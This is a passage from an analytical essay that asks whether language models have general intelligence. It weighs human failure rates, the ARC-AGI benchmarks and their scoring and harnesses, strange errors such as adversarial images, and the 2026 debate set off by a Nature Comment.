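The critic also needs evidence that the same kind of help wouldn't work for the machine. Rewording Wason's puzzle helped the students, and rewording altered riddles helped language models in the experiments by Malek and colleagues. If the students' improvement shows that they could reason all along, the models' improvement is some evidence that the models could too. Apple's experiment supports the critic, since explaining the method to the models didn't help.

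A critic may also excuse people because she already knows that they are intelligent. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong has also learned a language and made plans, so one wrong answer is only weak evidence that they lack intelligence. This reasoning becomes a double standard if the critic doesn't apply it to machines too. If a model has done well at many other tasks, she needs a reason to ignore those successes when she judges its failure.

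### What human failure rates tell us

The objection refutes the claim that a single failure proves general intelligence is absent. A critic can still make the weaker claim that the failure is evidence of absence, and can weigh that evidence by estimating from people's failure rate how often a generally intelligent system would fail.

Suppose that a proportion *h* of people fail a test, and that a generally intelligent machine would fail it equally often. By Bayes' theorem, a failure multiplies the odds that a machine is generally intelligent by *h* divided by the failure rate of machines that aren't. That rate is at most 1, so the odds can't fall below *h* times their previous value.

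In Frederick's study, 83% of subjects missed at least one of the three questions. A critic who starts with even odds that a machine is generally intelligent, and then sees it fail in the same way, should still put the chance at 45% or more. If only 2% of people failed the test, the machine's failure could lower that chance to about 2%. Critics can therefore learn much more from failures on tests that nearly everyone passes, which is one reason they like the ARC puzzles.

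These calculations assume that the human failure rate also applies to intelligent machines. That rate might be too high. If people fail a long puzzle because they are tired or bored, an intelligent machine would fail less often, so a machine's failure would be stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. Marcus makes this kind of argument in his remark about memory. The human rate might also be too low, because some tasks are harder for machines than for people. Almost every adult who can read can count the letters in a short word, but a language model receives words as tokens and may not have direct access to their spelling.

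One check is whether people and machines fail on the same questions. Ying and colleagues distinguish a human-level system, which matches people's accuracy, from a human-like one, which also resembles people in its mistakes and uncertainty. The human failure rate is a better guide for a human-like system, because similar mistakes suggest similar causes. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite evidence that the same questions tend to be hard for people and models, at least on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. But when Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from their riddles, the riddles became easier for people and harder for models. The human failure rate may therefore be a good guide to a model on one test but not on another.

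### Which people set the standard

Another reply is that critics should compare a machine with humanity as a whole, or with a typical adult, so it doesn't matter that some individuals fail. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* rejects the first standard. If AGI must be able to do anything that any human can do, it needs the abilities of a genius in every field, which no person has. A system can fall short of that standard and still be as generally intelligent as anyone alive.

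One commenter replies that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans, because most people can't do the things that make humanity impressive. This is a reasonable view about which machines will change the world. But someone who holds it should say that a machine lacks the abilities of the best scientists, not that it lacks general intelligence.

A better appeal to the species compares the person who fails a test to a dog that has lost a leg. The dog still belongs to a four-legged kind, and perhaps the person likewise belongs to a kind that normally passes. This could explain why we excuse the person, but it is unclear what kind a language model belongs to. If its kind is that one model, then a reliable failure is shared by every member, because all copies have the same weights. If its kind is language models in general, other members may pass.

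The typical adult is a more modest standard, but it doesn't help with tests that most adults fail, such as Wason's puzzle. It also doesn't help much with tests that require knowledge most adults lack. Another commenter notes that most people don't know the rules of chess, and suggests comparing machines with an average person who has had a month's training in the task. Training makes the comparison fairer, since it stops the critic from mistaking ignorance for inability, but it also changes the standard from what people can do to what they could learn to do.

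Majumdar thinks no version of the standard works, because people's abilities vary with culture and education, and people fail at tasks such as large-scale arithmetic that are trivial for machines. This seems too pessimistic. A critic can name a group of people and a set of tasks, and compare a machine with that group. But she has to accept that many people outside the group are generally intelligent, so a score below the group's average isn't enough to show that the machine lacks general intelligence. Luria's villagers, for example, would have scored far below university students on his syllogisms.

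### Failing many tests

The critic's best reply is that she relies on many tests. People fail a few of them, but a machine that lacks general intelligence should fail a lot.

Suppose there are 20 tests, and 90% of adults pass each one. If failures are independent, the chance that an adult passes all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A critic who required a machine to pass every test would set a standard that 88% of adults don't meet. But the average adult fails only two, and just 4% fail five or more. The chance of an adult failing more than half is about one in 1.4 million, so a machine that failed 15 of the 20 would be very unlike a person.

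Results on real tests aren't independent, since people who do badly on one tend to do badly on others. Suppose that one adult in five has a 30% chance of failing each test and everyone else has a 5% chance. 90% of adults still pass each test, but adults who fail more than half the tests are thousands of times more common than if everyone had the same 10% chance of failing each one. At the extreme, the same tenth of adults might fail every test.

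| How the failures are related | Adults who pass all 20 | Adults who fail more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | About 1 in 1.4 million |
| One adult in five is much more likely to fail | 29% | About 1 in 290 |
| The same adults fail every test | 90% | 1 in 10 |

When results on the tests are correlated, more people pass all of them, but more people also fail most of them. A critic therefore still has to rule out a single cause for the machine's failures, such as confusing instructions.

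She must also choose the 20 tests from a wide range of tasks, and not because the machine fails them. Someone could make people look just as bad by combining Wason's puzzle, the bat-and-ball problem, the Linda problem and some twelve-digit mental multiplication.

If the tests are fairly selected, the reply works well against a calculator, which would fail nearly all of them. It is harder to use against a language model that passes most of the tests, because the overall pattern might count in the model's favour. The critic could say that the model's few failures matter more than its many successes, but then she is no longer relying on the overall pattern.

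### Scoring against the whole population

Romero and colleagues want to replace "human-level" with scales based on the whole world's population. They object that researchers usually compare machines with whichever people are easy to recruit, such as students, and then reduce the results to an average. They propose 18 scales, for abilities and kinds of knowledge. A question that a proportion *p* of the world's population could answer has level −log *p*, with a base that they estimate for each scale. With a base of 10, a question that everyone could answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people could answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth could answer is at level 2.

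On these scales, a machine that fails a level 2 question has failed a question that 99% of people would also fail. Wason's puzzle would be at about level 1.4 if his subjects had been typical of the world's population. The scales would also show each of a system's abilities separately. Romero and colleagues find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other areas.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so they use a language model to adjust the results of existing tests for differences in age, schooling, health and language, among other things. When they checked its predictions against real results for groups who had taken the tests, the best versions of the method had low errors. But this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for people who rarely take such tests. A model trained mostly on what educated people write might badly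 misjudge how Luria's villagers would answer.

Their scales are also better at distinguishing hard questions than easy ones. With a base of 10, a question that 90% of people can answer is at level 0.05 and one that 99% can answer is at level 0.004, so they look almost the same. Yet a machine's failure on the second could be ten times stronger evidence against general intelligence, because only 1% of people fail it, compared with 10% for the first. A critic could separate such questions by applying the same formula to the proportion of people who fail, which would put the first at level 1 and the second at level 2.

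## Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines

A critic can avoid much of the human-failure objection by using only tests that nearly everyone passes, because few intelligent people will then share the machine's failure. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. The Decoder quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run competitions on the puzzles, as saying of this gap between people and AI, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

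A critic can apply this criterion without defining general intelligence, because it requires only a task and some people to try it. Chollet does define general intelligence, though, and his definition explains why he chose these tasks.

### Skill and efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires that skill. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in a passage that ARC Prize quotes. This efficiency is relative to what was built into the system, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

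Suppose two players win equally often at a new board game. One has played ten games and the other ten million. They have the same skill, but the first acquired it far more efficiently. Deep Blue was skilled at chess, but its programmers supplied most of the chess knowledge it used, whereas a person who plays well had to learn the game.

A score by itself measures only skill. To learn how efficiently test-takers acquire skill, a tester has to control what they know beforehand. Chollet therefore made puzzles that require only basic ideas, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist, and he tried to make each puzzle unlike all the others.

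### How an ARC puzzle works

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the test-taker sees pairs of coloured grids, usually between two and five. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

Suppose the first pair shows a blue square three cells above a grey line, and then the same square resting on the line. At least two rules fit: "move down three cells" and "fall until something is in the way". In the second pair, a red bar starts five cells above the line and also lands on it, which eliminates the first rule. In the third, a green square lands on top of a yellow one, so shapes can also stop on other shapes. The test grid has a wide shape above two columns of different heights. The test-taker has to work out that the shape will stop at the taller column,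 and then fill in the whole grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but she gets two attempts.

Many puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 set, have one rule like this. Those in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combine several. One requires the test-taker to crop the picture to a framed area, resize some coloured shapes, and fit them into holes of the same shape.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small video games instead. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells her the rules or how to win, so she must work them out by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

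### How many people solve the puzzles

Two people originally tested the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Two people are too few to tell us much about people in general. In *H-ARC* (2025), LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people on the public puzzles. The average score was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles, although 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. *Fast and flexible* (2021) reports a higher average, 83.8%, on 40 of the training puzzles.

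For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and his colleagues tested 407 people in person. They paid each person at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and a puzzle remained eligible only if at least two of them solved at least part of it within two attempts. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, it listed a "human panel" score of 100% and a human average of 60%. Chollet and colleagues later reported averages of 66% by test grid and 75% by puzzle.

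If a puzzle counts as solved when at least two panel members solve it, a panel can score 100% even though every member fails often. Suppose each of ten people has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, and their results are independent. The chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8%. Even a puzzle that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of meeting the two-person standard. People can solve a puzzle that meets this standard, but they may not find it easy.

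Chollet predicted in 2024 that "a smart human" would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training. That may be true, but his criterion refers to regular humans, and the average tester scored well below 95%. The human-failure objection therefore still applies when a machine fails any single ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, since many intelligent people fail it too, but it applies much less when a machine fails nearly all of them.

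The human results do support another of Chollet's claims, that the puzzles don't depend much on specialised training. Testers' occupations and their experience with mathematics, programming and puzzles had no clear relationship with how well they did.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation also says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. Ten members of the public were supposed to try each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Designers revised or dropped the rest. The 100% is therefore a result of how the games were selected, not a score anybody achieved.

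ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. These add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder for both people and machines, so people probably finish them less often.

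These figures may underestimate what people can do. Participants had about 20 minutes for each game, but half of all unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Because participants earned $5 for each game they finished, they had a reason to abandon a difficult game and try another. Some might have succeeded if they had kept going.

Machines are scored differently, on how many actions they need compared with people. For each level a machine completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the machine needed, caps this ratio at 1.15, and squares it. If a person needs 10 actions, a machine that needs 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level, and a machine that needs 20 scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

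At the benchmark's release, the foundation contrasted a human score of 100% with machine scores below 1%. But the 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the machine scores measure how much of the games a machine finished and how efficiently. The average tester would have scored well below 100% under the machines' scoring method, since most attempts at the public games left some levels unfinished.

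The gap between people and machines was still large. The best model averaged 0.5% across all the games. A player who finishes only the deliberately easy introductory level of a five-level game, at a typical human pace, scores about 6.7% on that game.

### How machines caught up

Machine scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Later in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next year scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Machines have since passed the average tester on that benchmark too.

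On ARC-AGI-3, four companies' leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% that September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra got the higher score using OpenAI's own methods of managing a long conversation.

| Benchmark | People's average | Panel of people | Early machine score | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
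| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 100% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 100% | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | About 85% (Gemini Deep Think, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 42% of public attempts finished | 100% | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The figures in a row don't all come from the same puzzles. For ARC-AGI-1, for example, the human average comes from public puzzles, while the machines' scores come from private ones.

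High scores can also come from practice. Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorisation. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the correct solutions. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not companies intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses these numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, though it doesn't show how much they helped. OpenAI also told the foundation that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

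The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones so that this kind of preparation would be less useful. Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't rule out practice on similar games. But with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines that finished the games to need many more actions than people.

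This is efficiency in Chollet's sense only if we ignore what Astra learned before the test. Astra learned each game from less experience of that game, but that doesn't show it needed less experience overall, because counting actions leaves out the enormous amount of text and other data in its training. Counting actions also leaves out cost: the run in which Astra used so few actions cost about $315 per game, while people were paid about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

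### The effect of the test set-up

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, the model chooses which notes to keep from one move to the next. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets long. Across all settings for how much it reasoned, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the second.

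OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress the conversation.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning adds an auxiliary demand. The model has to predict which of its thoughts it will need later. Henry Molaison might also have struggled with these games if he had to rely on his own notes. The 99.9% therefore seems the better guide to what Astra can do. The foundation uses the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should manage with it, and because it lets the foundation compare models from different companies on equal terms. The second reason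 is a good one. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% that Astra scored with that same harness.

A harness can also do part of the problem-solving. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run computer code to search through its earlier moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that such harnesses contain human strategies that work on some games and not others. To score 97.1%, Opus 4.6 had to read the grid and send its moves correctly, so neither problem explains its original zero. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, are general features that contain no strategy for playing ARC games.

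### What a gap shows and what closing it shows

After reporting the 99.9%, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. Its caution is consistent with Chollet's criterion, which covers every task that people find easy, not just one kind of game.

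If a machine can't do a task that people find easy, we can tell without defining intelligence that it isn't equal to people in every respect. But it doesn't follow that the machine lacks general intelligence. People are far worse than calculators at arithmetic, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. To conclude that the machine lacks it, a critic must also assume that anything with general intelligence can do whatever people find easy. The foundation's definition of AGI includes this assumption, since it requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Someone who thinks that apes have general intelligence will reject the assumption, since apes can't do many things that people find easy.

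The fact that nobody has found a task that people do easily and a machine does badly doesn't show that none exists. If none existed, that would be excellent evidence that the machine was generally intelligent, but whether anyone has found one depends partly on how hard people have looked, and where. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that take a few minutes on a screen and have a definite answer. Most adults could look after a neighbour's house for a month, but a benchmark of short puzzles wouldn't test whether a machine could.

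The history of the ARC benchmarks is more informative than any single score. The gap between people and machines reopened with ARC-AGI-2 and again with ARC-AGI-3, so success on one version had not fully carried over to the next. But machines needed about five years to do well on the first version, less than a year on the second, and six months on the third. This could be because tasks of this kind were becoming harder to find, or because companies were getting quicker at preparing for new benchmarks. A model that did well on an entirely new kind of task on the day the task was released would be better evidence for the first explanation.

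Chollet said in advance that he would keep looking for new tasks, so replacing a beaten test doesn't necessarily shift the standard. But the new tests must still be easy for ordinary people. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Few people could pass either test, so a critic who relied on one would face the human-failure objection again.

### Errors that few people would make

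Critics also point to single mistakes that seem too strange for an intelligent system to make. The standard examples are adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image-recognition network label a cat as a dog. Christian Szegedy and his colleagues described how to make them in 2014. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues concluded in 2015 that such networks had not learned the real concepts behind the labels. They compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoint.

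Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that strange errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. They think critics who infer this lack from such errors assume that all minds can be ranked on one scale, so that one ridiculous mistake on a very easy task is enough to place a system near the bottom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is such a scale. In their view, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments, and there is no single correct way to weigh those goals and environments against each other.

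They add that we should expect a system built very differently from a brain to fail in different places. A mistake that no person would make might therefore reveal only a narrow weakness. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test may be a sign of broad ability in a person, but not in a machine whose abilities aren't correlated in the same way.

A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues supports part of this. They altered photographs, in ways people can't see, so that a network would mistake a dog for a cat, for example, and labelled the altered pictures "cat". A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures learned to recognise ordinary photographs reasonably well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs. The first network had therefore responded consistently to useful information, rather than at random, but this doesn't show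 that it understood what a cat is.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, even after you have measured them both. This mistake might seem absurd by the standards of a machine that could measure the lines directly, but nobody takes it as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

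Optical illusions show that an intelligent being can make ridiculous and persistent errors. But an error matters less when a system can discover it and work around it, as people can with illusions. Someone who has measured the lines trusts the measurement, even though she still sees them wrongly. An image-recognition network that labels a strawberry as a toy poodle has no other way to check.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel limit their conclusion to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks. They also accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. On their view, a calculator can still be a clear negative case because it fails at almost every task, not just a few odd ones.

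### Telling a blind spot from a missing ability

A critic can reply that some errors are signs of a wider problem. A pupil who says that 7 × 8 is 54 has probably misremembered one fact. But if he says that 3 × 4 is 7, he may be adding the numbers because he doesn't know what the multiplication sign means. This could still be a slip, so his teacher can check by asking for 5 × 6. If he says 11, he probably can't multiply at all.

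The critic can test a machine in the same way, with tasks that look quite different but need the ability the machine seems to lack. If an image-recognition network mislabels a strawberry only after someone has altered particular pixels, and labels it correctly again when the picture is slightly blurred, it has a blind spot. If it also fails with drawings of strawberries, strawberries cut in half and strawberries in a bowl, it probably can't recognise strawberries in general.

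A researcher should also set similar tasks that don't need the ability. If the machine fails those too, the cause may be something else, such as the format of the test. She can also tell the machine that it has made a mistake and give it a way to check its answer. A machine that finds the error and avoids it next time is more like a person who misjudges a length by eye and corrects it with a ruler.

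The critic's argument doesn't depend on there being a single "general ability", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel might say does not exist. Some abilities, such as working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, are useful for so many goals that a system without them would be much less general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. The two sides can therefore agree to look at how wide a range of tasks the failure affects.

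In March 2026, models from four companies did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, a large set of games with different rules. This suggested that they couldn't explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal. But every game used the same harness, so the failures might have had a common cause, and OpenAI's later experiment showed that the harness contributed to them. It was probably not the whole explanation, since even three times Sol's official score of 7.8% is less than 24%. A critic had good evidence that those models were bad at learning unfamiliar games, but would have needed evidence from other kinds of task to say that they lacked general intelligence. By September, the best model was no longer bad at learning unfamiliar games.

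## The 2026 dispute over whether language models have human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment that *Nature* invited, four academics at the University of California San Diego concluded that language models were generally intelligent (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They wrote "The evidence is clear" seven months before GPT-6 Astra did well at unfamiliar games.

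### The argument in *Nature*

They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument is roughly this:

1. No sharp test separates things that have general intelligence from things that lack it.
2. People plainly have it, and a pocket calculator plainly lacks it.
3. We judge whether other people have it by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
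4. By that standard, the evidence for current language models is stronger than the evidence we ask of individual people.
5. The usual objections demand things that general intelligence doesn't require, or that individual people lack.
6. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

In the university's account of the Comment, Johnson describes three levels of evidence for premise 4. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and his co-authors think the best models have reached the first two levels.

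For premise 5, they answer ten objections, including that models have no body, no goals of their own and no sense of self. They say a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or surpass people. Chen told Johnson that people often expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which "no individual human can do".

A critic who argues from clear negative cases can accept the first two premises, since she also has no exact definition and relies on the same clear cases. But she groups language models with calculators, while Chen and colleagues group them with humans, and the method they share isn't enough to determine who is right.

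Chen and his co-authors have taken on the harder task, however, because they have to show that the abilities on their list are enough for general intelligence. Somebody who thinks lasting memory matters, for instance, will define the term more strictly. If supervaluationists are right, "language models have general intelligence" is true only if models qualify on every reasonable way of making the term precise. So Chen and his co-authors need to show in premise 5 that the stricter ways are unreasonable, and they can't do this just by pointing out that people are imperfect.

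### Feser on definition and simulation

Within days, Feser objected in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that this definition is useless. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" tasks are tasks that require intelligence, and that it is too broad because something that merely imitated intelligence would satisfy it. He compares Chen et al. to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that he has found some, even though pyrite is also yellow. He also says that abilities such as mathematics and language result from intelligence but are not its essence, just as being clear and liquid at room temperature is not the essence of water.

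Feser concludes that they can't tell us how to detect intelligence, since detecting it presupposes a definition. His own example suggests that a test the imitation would fail is enough. Long before anyone knew what gold was made of, prospectors told it from pyrite by hitting samples with a hammer, because gold flattens and pyrite shatters.

He also says that "we already know" that AI only simulates intelligence. This is consistent with his demand for a definition, because he has one. He holds that the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. He also claims, in the philosopher John Searle's terms, that algorithms respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. If both claims are true, no computer running an algorithm has concepts, so none is intelligent.

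Feser's position is therefore consistent, but it is an argument from a missing requirement. It should convince only people who accept his account of intelligence and of algorithms. Brain cells also respond to physical things, such as voltages and chemicals. If responding only to physical properties rules out understanding, it seems to rule out human understanding too. Feser can avoid this because he follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that the human intellect is not wholly physical. Readers who reject that view need another reason to treat brains and computers differently. One commenter on his blog asks how people learn meanings from physical signals.

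Feser compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however impressive it is, because the conjuror uses sleight of hand. But everybody agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, whereas the dispute about AI is largely over whether computation can amount to intelligence. The fact that engineers set out to imitate something also doesn't settle whether the result is the real thing. Cubic zirconia and laboratory-grown diamonds can both substitute for mined diamonds, but only the laboratory-grown ones are diamonds.

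Another commenter asks whether Feser's view implies that there is anything a computer will never do. Feser says that programs show that they don't understand when they get "tripped up", but that fixing the mistakes would only make the simulation more convincing. But if a success wouldn't make it any more likely that a machine understands, a failure can't make it less likely, because the probability before the test is an average of the probabilities after each possible result. He would do better to rest his case entirely on how the machines work.

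### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin, arguing against Chen and his co-authors at Daily Nous, uses the example of an enormous look-up table, which comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who described such a machine in 1981. Its programmers list every possible opening remark in a typed conversation and write a sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the other person might type next, and so on up to some maximum length. The machine looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply, so all the intelligence involved was the programmers'.

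The example shows that intelligence can't just be producing intelligent-looking replies. But premise 3 requires only that behaviour be good evidence of intelligence, and good evidence need not be conclusive.

The table would also be impossible to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates the table's size for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. With 10,000 choices for each word, the table needs 10,000^100, or 10^400, entries. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant because the example concerns what is possible in principle. That is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence is only behaviour, but someone who gets a sensible answer from a machine in a data centre can be certain that it isn't using Block's table.

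A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if each stored reply took a single bit, the model would have room for a vanishingly small share of the 10^400 conversations. If it replies sensibly to conversations chosen from across that range, it must use a procedure that works for cases it hasn't stored. Having such a procedure doesn't make it intelligent, since a calculator also handles sums it hasn't stored. But the table is a clear negative case because it doesn't work anything out, and that reason doesn't apply to the model.

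The same paper proposes a measure for detecting such tables. For a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each, the measure is log₂ *m* divided by the total storage, *mb*. With 1,024 entries of 10 bits, the result is 10/10,240, or about 0.001. With 1,048,576 entries of the same length, it is about 0.000002. The result falls as the table grows because each new entry takes as much storage as the last. A low result is a good sign that a system is only looking things up, but a high one would not show general intelligence, since a calculator is also compact.

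In a further reply, Maudlin cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs "need not be bigger than the visible universe". They are proof of this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

A more realistic worry is that a model relies on shallow statistics about which words follow which. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this view as treating models as real-world approximations of Block's machine, and calls it "increasingly untenable" as researchers learn more about how models work inside. In a well-known experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that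 activity, the network's next move usually fitted the altered position. The network had learned to keep track of the board, which a list of common sequences wouldn't do, though this ability falls far short of general intelligence.

### What a system's origin tells us

Maudlin's second argument doesn't depend on the table. Chen and his co-authors think it is unfair to accept behaviour as evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Maudlin answers that we infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence best explains it, and that the best explanation depends on everything else we know. We know that other people have brains like ours, grew up and went to school, and that engineers built language models in a very different way.

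He compares this to recognising fruit. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it isn't enough if you know that many people have been making imitation apples. Suppose real fruit always looks right at a glance and imitation fruit looks right 90% of the time. Something that looks right has a 99.9% chance of being real in a shop where one item in a thousand is an imitation, but only about a 53% chance in a theatre's props room where half the fruit is imitation.

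We can credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation because we already know a lot about people, including that their skills tend to go together. So the same behaviour can reasonably convince us about a person and leave us undecided about a machine. This is a problem for premise 4, because our accepting weak evidence about people doesn't show that weak evidence is enough for models.

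But Maudlin's argument supports asking for more evidence, not concluding that the model lacks human-level intelligence. Suppose only 1% of imitation fruits that look right outside also look right inside. If you cut open the fruit from the props room and it looks right inside, the chance that it is real rises to 99%. Similarly, a language model could be given a test that an imitative system would be very unlikely to pass. Maudlin says performance alone could never persuade him, because of the look-up table. That seems too strong, since we can rule out the table by other means.

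Turing proposed conversation as a sign of thought, but Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that this sign is now suspect because companies have trained machines to produce it. He calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This is a good objection to conversational tests, but it is weaker for tasks where sounding right isn't enough. Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He thinks consoling a lonely person is different, because the machine can supply words but not company.

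### Whether people and models are both black boxes

Judging a system only by its inputs and outputs treats it as a black box. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) sums up one use of this approach, "a bit crudely", as the view that GPT-4 looks intelligent, so it is. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors treat people and models alike as black boxes, when only people are. He argues that we don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and that intelligence is the only explanation we have for it. But people built language models to predict the next token, he says, so we know how they work and can explain what they do without appealing to intelligence.

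Vannacci is right that we know things about models that we don't know about people. Researchers can inspect every weight in a model and rerun it as often as they like. But knowing what engineers trained a model to do is different from knowing how it does it. We can infer very little about how somebody solves an equation from the fact that natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. Similarly, knowing that a model predicts the next token isn't enough to work out whether it completes a sum by remembering the answer or by adding. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

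Even a complete explanation of how a model works might not show that it lacks intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person does in terms of brain cells, we would have learned how people manage to be intelligent, not that they aren't. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. A machine that we understood completely could never meet this standard, however intelligent it was. It would be more reasonable to ask whether this kind of mechanism could produce intelligence, as we can with the look-up table.

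### A standard for how a system works

If critics want to judge machines by how they work, they need a standard that people also meet. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose one. They think that intelligence consists in the activity of trying, failing and revising, and that the finished answer is only a trace of it. Two systems are "weakly equivalent" if they give the same outputs. They are "strongly equivalent" to the extent that they share seven features of this activity:

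- making attempts and revising them
- returning to the same problem over time
- tolerating uncertainty
- responding to the material, as a painter responds to the canvas
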